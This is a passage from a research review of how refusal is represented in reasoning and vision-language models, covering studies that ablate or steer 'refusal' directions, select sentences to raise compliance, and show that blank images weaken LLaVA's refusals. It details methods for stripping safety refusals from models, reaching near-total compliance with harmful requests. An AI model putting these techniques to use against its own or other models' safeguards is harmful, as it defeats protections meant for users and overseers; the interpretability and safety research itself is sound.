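The two figures are compatible because the threshold applies to each prompt's average. The overall average of 0.562 on the 24 prompts counts unfinished generations as zeros, so the 60.1% of generations that finished must have averaged about 0.94. If two of a prompt's five chains never finish and the answers from the other three average 0.94, the prompt's average is 0.56 and it does not count as refused. With three unfinished chains, the average drops to 0.38 and the prompt counts as refused, even though the model never declined it.

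The 39.9% rate also applies only to the 24 prompts. If chains on the larger set had independently failed to finish at that rate, about 32% of prompts would have had at least three unfinished chains, but only 7.0% fell below the threshold. The model therefore probably finished more often on the larger set, though Yamaguchi and colleagues do not report the rate there. The 7.0% may overstate how often the model still refused, and the other 93.0% can include prompts with several broken generations.

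For this model, removing the end-of-prompt direction almost eliminated refusal in the outputs that finished, but it left many outputs unfinished. Removing the CoT direction left far fewer unfinished, at 4.1%, but many of the hardest requests still received no compliant answer.

### Changes in the reasoning text

Ablation also changes what the models write before they answer. For each model, Yamaguchi and colleagues publish one output with ablation and one without. In all three distilled models, the ordinary reasoning begins by mentioning a question or a user's request, while the ablated reasoning begins by treating the task as the model's own. The opening-sentence experiment had linked the first kind of opening to refusal and the second to compliance. In GPT-OSS-20B, the ordinary reasoning states that policy disallows the request, while the ablated reasoning includes possible innocent interpretations,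 such as a piece of fiction. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reports that this model's own reasoning can lead it to refuse or to comply.

The published pairs are single examples, so they do not show how common the change is. If it is common, ablation may affect the answers partly by changing the reasoning.

### Losses on reasoning benchmarks

The researchers measured side effects on three benchmarks of harmless problems: AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and BBEH Mini (a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks). Performance fell in ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, typically by 5% to 30% in relative terms. For example, a 20% loss would take a model from 50% correct to 40%.

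They ran these benchmarks only with the CoT direction removed. It is therefore unknown how much removing the end-of-prompt direction lowers scores, though the broken generations suggest that the drop could be large in GPT-OSS-20B. But in Qwen3-8B, ablating that direction slightly reduced the number of unfinished generations.

The losses are larger than in chat models, where accuracy dropped by less than 1% on average, but the two studies used different benchmarks. Arditi and colleagues used mostly multiple-choice questions, without the chat template. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens to solve one problem, and ablation changes the activations at every token, so small disturbances could accumulate into a wrong answer. AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems, so a model that normally solves ten would show a relative loss of 10% if it missed one more.

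The two studies also used different rules to select the vector. Arditi and colleagues rejected any candidate whose removal noticeably changed the model's output on harmless instructions. Yamaguchi and colleagues required only that most generations on harmful prompts stay complete and coherent. This looser rule could have caused some of the extra damage, but Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest instead that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models. Testing that explanation would require applying the same selection rule and benchmarks to both kinds of model.

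### The earlier "caution" direction

*Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), the first version of the same paper, studied only the distilled Llama model and made stronger claims about where the model decides whether to refuse.

The researchers began with 81 responses to harmful prompts, each a clear refusal or clear compliance. A classifier trained on activations from the first 150 tokens of the reasoning predicted whether the model would refuse better than one trained on activations from the last three template tokens. They held out only a quarter of the responses, about 20, for testing, so the comparison is based on few cases.

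They then computed the difference in means over those 150 tokens. They named the resulting vector the "caution" direction because activations aligned with it most strongly where the reasoning discussed legal or ethical concerns. Ablating it raised the average StrongREJECT score on 116 harmful prompts from 0.01 to 0.71, and ablating a version extracted from slightly more data raised the score to 0.78. The starting score is misleadingly low because they had selected prompts that the model refused in a single run. Over five runs per prompt, the unmodified model averaged 0.14, and most of the increase remains against that baseline.

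They also added the caution direction to the activations on harmful prompts that the model had answered, taken from the data set used to extract the direction. This lowered the average score from 0.93 to 0.24. The result shows that the direction can restore refusal of harmful requests, but not that it makes the model refuse harmless ones, which was the test of sufficiency in chat models.

Another experiment applied the interventions only while the model was writing its reasoning. Ablation then raised the score to 0.69, compared with 0.78 when it also covered the prompt and the answer. Most of the effect on the answer therefore arises during the reasoning. The experiment does not show how much of this effect comes from the written text, because the answer tokens can also draw on the altered activations of the reasoning tokens.

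Ablating a direction taken from the end-of-prompt tokens gave a score of only 0.06. In the 2025 version, this result is presented as confirmation that the model decides mostly within its chain of thought. However, the comparison favoured the caution direction because both vectors came from a layer chosen for how clearly it separated the reasoning activations.

The 2026 version uses a separately chosen layer for each direction. The end-of-prompt direction then did better in the same Llama model. On the 24 prompts, it was still much weaker than the CoT direction in that model, but at least as effective as the CoT direction in the other three. The 2026 version therefore claims less about where refusal resides, and it adds the capability benchmarks that the first version listed as missing.

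### Comparison with chat models

The claim that ablation is less reliable in reasoning models depends on comparing experiments that used different prompts and measures. The chat-model study scored one response per request, using phrase matching and a safety classifier, and did not restrict its requests to those that several models always refused. Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged many sampled responses and used a graded score. They did not repeat their tests on chat models, such as the ordinary chat version of Llama-3.1-8B.

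There is limited evidence that ablation is less reliable in reasoning models than in chat models. It also failed in some chat models: Llama-2 models with their default system prompt still refused most harmful requests after ablation. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B often failed to give a compliant answer to the 24 hardest prompts after ablation, but nobody has shown how chat models would do on those prompts. In the distilled Llama model, ablating the CoT direction removed nearly all refusals. The results do show that a direction extracted at the usual position can work poorly in one reasoning model and well in another.

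The studies also differ in how old their models are. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared older and newer releases of several model families and found that refusal had not become uniformly harder to remove.

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single direction controls refusal in the reasoning model Qwen3-14B. Ablating the direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it lowered compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. The paper also reports that the refusal signal along this direction weakens as the reasoning grows longer. The experiments used requests from JailbreakBench and Alpaca, as Arditi and colleagues had, so they are the closest available match to the chat-model experiments. The effects are about as large as those in chat models, so a model's ability to reason does not by itself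 prevent one direction from controlling its refusals.

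## Steering one model with its reasoning fixed, removed or rewritten

Intervening while a model reasons changes both the words it writes and the activations its answer draws on, and the experiments with the caution direction could not separate these effects. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), Kia-Jüng Yang, Dominik Meier and colleagues tried to separate them by steering DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal while keeping its original chain of thought, removing it, or letting the model write a new one. They concluded that refusal depends on both the activations and the written reasoning.

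### Five combinations of steering and reasoning

The researchers computed difference-in-means directions from 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless requests from Alpaca. They took one direction from the last end-of-prompt token and another from the end of the marker that closes the chain of thought. To steer the model, they subtracted a multiple of a direction from one layer's activations at every token.

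The test set was 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, all of which the model refused without steering. The model always picked the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so each request produced one response per condition. The last column of the table gives the 95% confidence interval for a sample of 100 requests.

| Chain of thought | Direction subtracted | Compliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
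| Original | None | 0% | |
| Original | End-of-prompt | 39% | 30–49% |
| Original | End-of-thinking | 43% | 34–53% |
| None | End-of-prompt | 70% | 60–78% |
| Rewritten under steering | End-of-prompt | 94% | 88–97% |
| Rewritten under steering | None | 48% | 38–58% |

When the researchers kept the original reasoning, the model wrote only a new answer. In the last condition, they gave the unmodified model the reasoning written under steering and had it write the answer.

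Steering the model while keeping its reasoning fixed raised compliance from 0% to 39%, which measures the effect of steering that does not pass through new text. Using the rewritten reasoning without steering raised compliance to 48%, which measures the effect of the words alone. Combining the two raised it to 94%, compared with an expected 68% if they had acted independently. Even if the 39 and 48 requests did not overlap, they would total only 87, so at least 7 requests received a compliant answer only when steering and rewritten reasoning were combined. These results fit the claim that the activations and the reasoning text each carry part of the refusal, provided that the same layer and steering strength apply throughout.

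The researchers also base the claim on the condition without reasoning. Removing the original chain of thought raised compliance under steering from 39% to 70%, which they take as evidence that this text counteracts the steering and partly restores the refusal signal.

The 48% is the share of requests answered. The paper's abstract mistakenly describes it as the share of the steering effect that the rewritten reasoning retains, which is 48 out of 94, or 51%. In the caution experiment, ablation during the reasoning alone kept 88% of the full effect, but it left the altered activations in place for the answer, whereas Yang, Meier and colleagues kept only the text of the reasoning. The gap between 88% and 51% suggests that those activations matter too, although the two studies used different directions, interventions and scores.

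### Sampling error and the choice of layer

The gaps between 39% and 70%, 70% and 94%, and 94% and 48% are too large to be sampling error. Every condition used the same 100 requests, so the exact test depends on how many individual outcomes changed, but all three gaps would be statistically significant whatever that number was.

The end-of-prompt and end-of-thinking directions, at 39% and 43%, would not differ significantly under any overlap, so there is no evidence that a direction taken after the reasoning works better than one taken before it. Whether the gap between 39% and 48% is significant depends on the overlap, so the data do not show whether steering or rewritten text has the larger effect on its own.

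These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of requests. Compliance also varied across layers, and the table gives the highest steering rates the researchers found. Picking the highest of several noisy results biases the reported rate upwards. If ten layers all had a true rate of 35% and their errors were independent, the highest measured rate would average about 42%. The real bias is probably smaller, because the researchers tested every layer on the same requests, so the errors would tend to coincide. The bias is unlikely to explain the large gaps, but it makes the exact rates less reliable.

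The result may also depend on steering strength, which the paper does not report. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports steering experiments that required tuning the strength for each model. In Phi-4-reasoning, Gemma-4-E4B-it and GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers found only partial or one-directional effects and no strength that cleanly reversed behaviour. The 39% rate with fixed reasoning could therefore reflect the strength used as well as the reasoning text counteracting the steering.

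### Grading the answers

Searching for refusal phrases works poorly on this model. Yang, Meier and colleagues labelled 50 of its responses by hand and found that phrase matching correctly classified every compliant answer but only 36% of refusals. The overall accuracy of 68% implies that the sample contained 25 of each, so the method identified 9 of the 25 refusals. The model often declines by discussing how sensitive or unethical a request is, without a stock apology. Phrase matching would count those refusals as compliance and inflate the measured compliance rates.

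Llama Guard did better, recognising 84% of refusals and 88% of compliant answers. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2025) made a larger comparison, checking four graders against 272 human-labelled responses from six reasoning models, including this one. Phrase matching was 70.2% accurate and Llama Guard was 88.2% accurate.

If the classifier mislabelled 16% of refusals, about 16 of the 100 baseline refusals would count as compliance, but the baseline compliance rate is 0%. The classifier must therefore make fewer mistakes on the model's ordinary refusals than on the hand-labelled sample. It may still make more mistakes on steered answers, which can be harder to classify. One answer that the paper presents as compliance outlines several methods and then recommends defensive security work instead, and a yes-or-no label doesn't measure how much help such an answer gives.

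The 0% baseline is surprising. It means the model refused all 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Jiang and colleagues also used greedy decoding, but judged only 46.6% of the same model's responses to 310 StrongREJECT requests to be safe. They assessed the reasoning and the answer together, so a refusal that followed harmful reasoning could still count as unsafe. Different requests or prompt formats may explain the rest of the difference.

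Under greedy decoding, a request also counts as refused even if the model would comply in many sampled responses. Some of the compliance under steering may therefore come from any disturbance that changes the model's reasoning. This is unlikely to explain most of the 94%. The 2025 caution experiment also used prompts that the model had refused in a single run, and its score rose only slightly on new runs. Steering with a random vector of the same length would test this directly.

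### An empty chain of thought

A model fine-tuned to reason before it answers is in an unusual state when its reasoning is missing. The experiment needs another control, in which the model answers without reasoning or steering. Otherwise, the 70% could include compliance caused by the missing reasoning.

Jiang and colleagues ran a similar control on the DeepSeek-R1 models, forcing each response to begin with an empty reasoning block. The answers were safer than with ordinary reasoning. Compliance with the JailbreakBench requests was therefore probably low without reasoning or steering, which would mean that steering caused most of the 70% compliance.

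Their result is compatible with the claim that reasoning reinforces refusal, because that claim applies only to chains that end in refusal. They tested requests that the models often answered, while all 100 original chains in the steering experiment led to refusals. Reasoning can make a model less safe on average and still support refusal when the model does refuse.

Steering may also have worked better without reasoning because the direction came from the last end-of-prompt token. Without reasoning, the answer starts almost immediately after that token. A chain of thought puts hundreds of tokens between them, so the direction may fit the activations less well by the time the answer begins. Replacing the original reasoning with neutral text of the same length would test whether the distance or the content of the reasoning makes steering less effective.

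Some of the original reasoning chains mostly discuss ethics and law, but others work through the harmful task at length before the model refuses. One published example of compliance under fixed reasoning comes from a chain of the second kind, so the text already leaned towards compliance before any steering. The paper does not break down the 39% by type of reasoning.

Yang, Meier and colleagues observed that the original chains of thought tend to contain ethical justifications that the steered chains lack. They did not check this across all samples or test whether removing those passages increases compliance. The passages might cause the refusal, or they might result from the model's existing tendency to refuse. Deleting only those passages would help distinguish these possibilities, especially if the results were compared with those from deleting other passages of similar length.

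Harmful reasoning sometimes leads to a safe answer even without intervention. When Jiang and colleagues graded the reasoning and the answer separately on StrongREJECT requests, 22.4% of responses combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer, and 34.8% were unsafe in both, so about 39% of unsafe reasoning chains ended in a safe answer. In the steering experiment, the unmodified model still refused 52% of the time after reading the rewritten reasoning. The two rates come from different requests, but both show that the reasoning only partly controls the answer.

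### A model that depends on its opening sentence

Rewriting may have an unusually large effect on this model because, in the resampling study, the first sentence of its reasoning often determined whether it refused. Steering may therefore only need to change how the reasoning opens, after which the text makes the model more likely to comply. The paper shows both the original and the steered reasoning for only one request, which fits this explanation. In the original, the model soon mentions that the user is asking for something, while in the steered version it treats the task as its own.

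*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) found similar sensitivity with a different method. For one request from SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, the model had an estimated 70% chance of complying after an opening that began "Okay, so I need to" and 40% after one that began "Alright, so I need to". Each estimate comes from only ten completions, so the exact gap is uncertain.

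They then showed that choosing among the model's own sentences can substantially change how often it refuses, without editing its activations. At each step, the model proposed several next sentences, a probe used the activations to estimate how likely each was to lead to compliance, and the method kept the one with the highest or lowest score. On SORRY-Bench, compliance was 70.2% without selection, 29.0% when the method favoured refusal and 89.5% when it favoured compliance. The selection continued through the final answer, so these figures do not measure the effect of the reasoning alone.

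The same study compared sentence selection with activation steering, which adds or subtracts a difference-in-means direction. At steering strengths that caused fewer than 10% additional responses to be badly formatted, activation steering changed refusal slightly more than sentence selection did in the distilled Llama model. Across six behaviours, however, activation steering raised the perplexity of the output in 9 of 12 cases, compared with 1 of 12 for sentence selection. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and a rise often indicates less natural writing. In GPT-OSS-20B, activation steering broke almost all outputs on the refusal task, while sentence selection could lower compliance from 15.7% to 3.3% or raise it to 43.3%.

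The five conditions could therefore produce a different pattern in GPT-OSS-20B, where decisions also seem to form more gradually. Yang, Meier and colleagues tested only the distilled Llama model and list this as a limitation.

### The 94% and the single-direction account

In one sense, the 94% supports the single-direction account, because subtracting one vector at one layer made the model answer nearly every request it had refused. Chat models also write freely in the original tests, so free generation is the closest equivalent. When the model writes its own reasoning, one direction appears to control refusal about as well as it does in many chat models.

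The lower rate with fixed reasoning can't be fairly compared with the rate for chat models, because a steered chat model can begin with a different first word, which then influences the rest of its answer. An equivalent test would begin a chat model's answer with several sentences from its own refusal and then steer the model. Steering might fail there too. Without that test, the drop from 94% to 39% does not show that reasoning models represent refusal differently from chat models.

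With the original reasoning in place, 61% of answers remained refusals after steering with the end-of-prompt direction. This counts against the stronger claim that the projection onto one direction determines at every moment whether the model refuses. The reasoning text can affect the answer only through the activations the model computes from it, so some of those activations must sustain refusal in a way that this steering does not remove. They may lie along other directions, or the steering vector may be wrong for that point in the response.

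Kortukov and colleagues provide some evidence for the second possibility. Probes trained only on activations from final answers predicted the eventual behaviour poorly early in the reasoning. Probes trained on activations from the whole response did better, and the gap narrowed towards the end of the reasoning. The activations that predict an outcome may therefore differ from those that accompany it once the model is answering. Because the probes only test prediction, these results do not show which directions cause refusal.

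Yang, Meier and colleagues also left part of the original definition untested. They did not add the direction to the model's activations on harmless requests to see whether it would refuse them, and they did not measure side effects on harmless tasks. They subtracted the direction instead of ablating it. Their 94% result therefore shows that pushing activations towards the harmless average can stop refusal, but not that refusal depends on the component along this direction.

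The results suggest that intervening on one direction early in the response can effectively control whether the model refuses, while the reasoning text and the activations computed from it can sustain the outcome later. Joint encoding is a reasonable description of this. It is compatible with single-direction mediation if mediation means only that one intervention changes the final behaviour when the model generates freely.

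### Subtraction and ablation in the same model

Subtracting an end-of-prompt direction removed 94% of this model's refusals on JailbreakBench. In the four-model study, ablating an end-of-prompt direction removed about 74% of its refusals on the full test set, assuming ablation did not make the model refuse prompts it had answered before. Ablating the CoT direction removed about 99%, so subtraction is not always stronger than ablation.

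Ablating a direction and subtracting along it can have different effects. Suppose harmful requests have an average projection of 1 along the direction and harmless ones an average of −4. Ablation sets the projection of a typical harmful request to 0, which is still closer to the harmful average. Subtracting the full difference of 5 moves it to −4, the harmless average. Ablation would leave the model more likely to refuse than subtraction would, even though the direction separates the two groups well.

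The directions also differ, because Yamaguchi and colleagues grouped requests by the model's behaviour, whereas Yang, Meier and colleagues used harmless everyday tasks as the comparison group. The second vector therefore captures more of the difference in harmfulness, and subtracting it could make the model treat a dangerous request as an ordinary one. The prompts and graders differed too, so the gap between 74% and 94% cannot be attributed to subtraction itself. Applying both operations to both vectors on one set of prompts would show how much each difference contributes.

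## Separate directions for harm, refusal and trust in the reasoning

Refusals that persist after steering along one direction may depend on other directions. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, looked for such directions in GPT-OSS-120B, the larger version of GPT-OSS-20B. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes both as text-only models with a full chain of thought and adjustable reasoning effort.

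### Three vectors in GPT-OSS-120B

The study reports three separable directions in the residual stream. A harmful vector captures how harmful the prompt appears before the model has reasoned about it, and a refusal vector corresponds to the one found in chat models. A mismatch vector tracks whether the chain of thought fits the prompt. The researchers steered the model along each vector and also made it continue from reasoning it had not written. The abstract gives no numbers for the results and does not explain how the researchers extracted the vectors.

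Steering along the harmful vector changed the model's behaviour smoothly, but strong steering reduced its general abilities. The refusal vector gave the cleanest linear separation of the three, but steering along it made the model deliberate endlessly. Steering against the mismatch vector, towards a good fit between prompt and reasoning, made the model comply immediately, while steering along it caused self-doubt and looping reasoning. Combining mismatch steering with altered reasoning weakened refusal more than either did alone, and had fewer side effects than refusal steering.

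The researchers conclude that refusal in this model depends on an early harm signal, the written reasoning, and a coupling that determines whether the reasoning overrides the signal. They interpret the mismatch vector as this coupling, or as the model's trust in its own reasoning.

If the vector controls trust in the reasoning, increasing that trust should make refusal firmer when the reasoning supports refusal, and lead to compliance only when the reasoning supports compliance. A vector that controlled compliance itself would produce it regardless of the reasoning. The combined result supports the trust interpretation because the content of the reasoning made a difference. The loops are weaker evidence, since GPT-OSS-20B also looped or broke down when researchers ablated or steered along refusal directions.

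A mismatch vector is also easy to confound with harm. If every mismatched example paired a harmful prompt with harmless reasoning, the difference in means would include the harmfulness of the prompt. A balanced design would also include harmless prompts with harmful reasoning, and would subtract the average of both kinds of matched examples from the average of both kinds of mismatched examples. Harmful prompts and harmful reasoning would then appear equally often on each side, so their effects would cancel out.

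### Separation without control

A direction can separate refused prompts from answered ones almost perfectly and still have little influence on refusal. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the model refuses whenever the first exceeds 2. Refused prompts average (3, 3) and answered prompts average (1, 1). Within each group, the variance is 0.25 for the first number and 0.01 for the second. The second number therefore separates the groups better, although it has no effect on the decision.

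A classifier trained on these activations will rely mostly on the second number. If the numbers vary independently, linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a standard way to find a separating direction, divides each number's difference in means by its variance within the groups. The weights are 2/0.25 = 8 and 2/0.01 = 200, so the direction is (1, 25). Ablating it from (3, 3) leaves about (2.9, −0.1), so the model still refuses. The difference in means points along (1, 1), and ablating that direction leaves (0, 0), so the model complies.

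Steering along a poorly chosen direction can also cause damage. If the second number helped control when the reasoning ends, pushing it far outside its usual range could keep the model reasoning indefinitely without changing its decision. The refusal vector in GPT-OSS-120B may behave this way, but the reported effects don't establish the cause.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, found that Llama-3.1-8B's activations helped predict its errors on medical exam questions, but steering them did not reliably correct its answers. A classifier used the activations to detect errors on questions that the model usually answered correctly. It was 71.6% accurate, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. Liu then tried 29 steering configurations on 1,273 questions, and none produced a reliable improvement. Steering for refusal worked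 in the same setup, so a faulty implementation is an unlikely explanation.

The classifier was only slightly better than guessing, so this case alone doesn't show that a strong signal can be useless for control. Liu also cites a clinical triage study in which internal activations ranked a random hazardous case above a random safe one 98% of the time, but four interventions failed to use that information.

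Liu contrasts medical errors, where steering fails, with refusal, where it succeeds. Only 11.9% of the direction for medical errors was specific to them, and the rest overlapped with the general difference between correct and incorrect answers. For refusal, 99.9% of the direction was specific. Liu suggests that such overlap predicts when steering will fail, but two behaviours are too few to establish a trend. If the refusal vector in GPT-OSS-120B overlaps more with the computations that sustain reasoning, that could explain why steering along it disrupts deliberation.

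### Topic directions in Qwen3

A forum post, *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models* (2025), argues that larger reasoning models have several refusal directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues had found in chat models. The experiment used 1,271 harmful prompts from five collections, grouped by meaning into 74 topics. A language model wrote harmless counterparts, such as a question about making a website to match one about making a bomb. Taking the difference in means within topics produced 12 directions, with cosine similarities of around 0.3.

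The author then edited the weights of Qwen3 models to remove one or more of these directions, choosing those least similar to the others. Two language models, one lenient and one strict, judged the edited models' long answers to harmful prompts. Removing a single direction was not enough to reduce refusal in Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, but removing several was.

Other experiments contradict the claim that one direction is not enough for these models. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed most refusals in Qwen3-8B by ablating one direction, and *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* reports the same result for Qwen3-14B. The forum author may have removed a less effective vector.

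The topic directions could also work better together even if refusal depended on only one underlying direction, u. Suppose each topic direction consists of u plus a part specific to its topic, and all these parts are perpendicular to u and to one another. A cosine similarity of 0.3 between topic directions would then mean that u supplies 30% of each one's squared length. Ablating k topic directions would remove this fraction of the squared length of an activation along u:

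0.3k / (0.3k + 0.7)

The result is 30% for one direction, 56% for three and 84% for all 12. The average of the 12 directions would also remove 84% by itself. Ablating that average would therefore be a useful control. If it worked as well as ablating all 12, the topic directions would not be evidence of separate refusal mechanisms. In chat models, the direction that Joad and colleagues built from all their categories had such a broad effect.

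The post's other arguments for several dimensions are weaker. One is that difference-in-means directions and classifier directions do not align perfectly, but they can differ even when a single number determines refusal. In the two-number example, where this is the case, the LDA direction and the difference in means have a cosine similarity of only 0.73. Another argument is that classifiers trained from different random starting points produced different directions. Replying to a reader, the author attributed this largely to the original data set, which had only about 120 examples, mostly about cybersecurity.

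The author also tested the edited models on 100 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, and found little loss of accuracy except in Qwen3-14B. A score of about 75% on 100 questions has a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way, so the test could easily miss a moderate loss.

### Skipped reasoning in the DeepSeek distillations

A model can also avoid a topic by not reasoning about it. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) studied three Qwen-based distillations of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. It used 513 harmful prompts, 500 harmless ones, and 1,455 politically sensitive ones from data sets of questions likely to be censored in China. On sensitive prompts, the models often closed their reasoning block immediately and went straight to the answer. Cyberey and Evans call this "thought suppression" and consider it a form of censorship separate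 from refusal.

| Model size | Type of prompt | Refusal phrase in answer | Skipped reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Harmful | 6.63% | 1.95% | 0.97% |
| 1.5B | Sensitive | 24.95% | 59.79% | 24.81% |
| 7B | Harmful | 23.00% | 5.07% | 4.29% |
| 7B | Sensitive | 32.44% | 75.26% | 31.48% |
| 32B | Harmful | 25.73% | 2.92% | 2.53% |
| 32B | Sensitive | 43.57% | 74.78% | 41.58% |

When the models refused sensitive prompts, they skipped the chain of thought 95% to 99% of the time, compared with 10% to 19% when they refused harmful prompts. On harmless prompts, they skipped it at most 3% of the time.

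The models also skipped reasoning without using a refusal phrase on 33% to 44% of sensitive prompts. Some of the published answers of this kind repeat Chinese government positions. Others could be refusals that phrase matching missed, as it did in the distilled Llama model.

To find a vector for this behaviour, Cyberey and Evans scored each prompt using the model's prediction for the first token of its reasoning. The score is the probability of a token that ends the reasoning immediately minus the probability of one that begins it normally, so it runs from −1 to 1. They then subtracted the average activation on low-scoring prompts from the average on high-scoring ones, giving more weight to prompts with scores further from 0.

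In the 7-billion-parameter model, projections onto this vector closely tracked the scores on separate prompts. Steering along the vector made the model more likely to skip its reasoning, and steering against it made normal reasoning more likely. Just removing the activation's component along the vector made skipped and normal reasoning about equally likely.

This is good evidence that the vector controls whether the model reasons. The evidence that it removes censorship from the answers is weaker, because it consists of selected examples, including one in which the steered model discusses why the Tiananmen Square protests are taboo. The change in those answers could come from the steering itself or from the reasoning the model now writes. Forcing an unsteered model to reason about the same prompts would help distinguish the two.

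Cyberey and Evans suggest that the developers may have introduced thought suppression as a separate form of control. The distilled models could also have learned it by imitating DeepSeek-R1's outputs, if the larger model skipped its reasoning on similar questions. In either case, a refusal direction taken from harmful prompts might not capture thought suppression, since the models usually reason about those prompts.

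### The harm signal before reasoning

The harmful vector in GPT-OSS-120B supposedly captures a signal that exists before the model reasons. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) measured such a signal in four model families and then checked whether it persists in Qwen3-8B's thinking mode. The study used LDA to find a harm direction at every layer and projected the activation of the last prompt token, before the model had generated any text, onto each one.

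These projections tend to rise steadily from layer to layer on harmful prompts, while they stay flat or fluctuate on harmless ones. The researchers recorded the onset layer, where the projection first passes a threshold, and the share of steps between neighbouring layers at which it rises. For jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, the onset layer in Qwen3-8B averaged 7.1 with thinking and 7.4 without. The share of rising steps was 0.81 with thinking and 0.83 without. A classifier based on the shape of these projections had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 83.4 with thinking and 84.7 without.

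The similarity of these results is limited evidence about whether learning to reason changes the signal. The paper gives the same two values, 7.4 and 0.83, for jailbreak prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, so the figures for Qwen3-8B without thinking may be a copying error. Qwen3-8B also uses the same weights in both modes, and a setting in the chat template turns thinking on or off. Each token's activations depend only on that token and those before it, so the activations for the user's request should be nearly identical in both modes. Comparing a chat model with a reasoning model trained from it would be a better test.

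The harm signal does have some effect on refusal in chat models. Mohammad and Bayazıt removed the harm direction at a single middle layer on 200 jailbreak prompts that the models normally refused. Refusal fell from 94.5% to 61.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 93.0% to 58.5% in OLMo2-7B. Removing the direction at an early or late layer lowered refusal by at most 6.5 points. Later layers may have restored part of the signal, so the remaining refusals don't measure how much refusal is independent of the harm signal.

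Reblitz-Richardson found a more specific link between harm and refusal in OLMo-3 by swapping parts of the activations between matched requests. Swapping a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as swapping a wider set of directions for moral content, but the model's moral judgements changed more as the swapped set grew. About three-quarters of the causal input to refusal lay outside this moral content, so harmfulness only partly determines whether the model refuses.

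In GPT-OSS-20B, the harm signal also appears well before the refusal decision within a single forward pass. *How Models Say No* reports that a probe could distinguish harmful from harmless content with 91% accuracy by layer 7 of 24, while the refusal decision did not settle until around layer 20. This gap is between layers, and a chain of thought adds a separate delay between the prompt and the answer.

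A harm signal can therefore appear early even when the decision to refuse or comply comes later. This would explain why activations at the end of the prompt predict most refusals in reasoning models, while some outcomes still depend on the chain of thought.

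## Adding an image to a harmful request in LLaVA-type models

LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023, joins the image encoder CLIP to the chat model Vicuna. It refuses most harmful requests in text but often answers the same requests when the user attaches a picture, even a blank one. The earliest explanation is that Vicuna learned to refuse from text alone, so its refusals depend on activations staying in the range that text produces, and adding an image moves them out of that range.

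### The effect of a blank image

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested this account in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, using two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and ShareGPT4V, a similar model also built on Vicuna. They posted a preprint with the same main results in October 2024. Their main data set, VLSafe, pairs 1,110 harmful requests with harmless pictures. The text contains the whole request, so the model can answer without using the picture.

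The researchers ran each request in five versions and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judge the answers. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Input | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with original picture | 61.53 | 31.80 | 57.09 |
| Text with blank image | 56.87 | 38.51 | 52.36 |
| Text with picture under random noise | 57.21 | 32.88 | 55.29 |
| Text with caption instead of picture | 5.52 | 1.25 | 5.32 |
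| Text alone | 1.91 | 0.68 | 4.13 |

A blank image reduces refusals about as much as the original picture does, so the picture's content explains little of the failure. After training on images, the same models still refuse nearly every harmful request when there is no image (last row), which is evidence that the training did not erase their ability to refuse.

The effect is much smaller on other requests. LLaVA-7B gave unsafe answers to 12.73% of 330 jailbreak prompts when they were sent as text alone, and to 23.94% when they were sent with a blank image.

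Liu and colleagues then plotted the last token's activations for all five versions, and the inputs with images formed clusters separate from the text inputs. This confirms that an image moves the activations, but not that the movement weakens refusal, because any consistent change to the input could produce separate clusters.

### Subtracting the whole shift

To test whether the movement matters, the researchers reversed it. Their method, Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM), estimates the shift from an image without content and removes it from the activation of the real input:

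h′ = h_image + α(h_text − h_blank)

Here h_image is the activation for the request with its picture, h_text is the activation for the text alone, and h_blank is the activation for the text with a meaningless image. With α = 1, the method removes the full estimated shift. It changes only the last token's activation, at every layer.

For example, with the earlier refusal direction r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), a harmful text request with activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2.0. If adding a photograph shifts the activation by (−2, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), the projection falls to 0.4. If a blank image would have shifted it by (−1.5, −0.5), CMRM reverses that shift by adding (1.5, 0.5), which gives (1.5, 1) and a projection of 1.7. The result still differs from the text activation by (−0.5, 0), which is this photograph's contribution beyond the effect of any image. CMRM leaves that difference in place so that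 the model can still use the photograph.

The sample-level version of CMRM computes a separate difference for each request. The dataset-level version uses one vector for all requests, the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. Standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average, which would discard the part of the shift that all requests share, so the method presumably skips that step. The paper's final formula subtracts h_text − h_blank instead of adding it. This is probably a sign error, because it would push the activation further from text and contradicts the paper's derivation.

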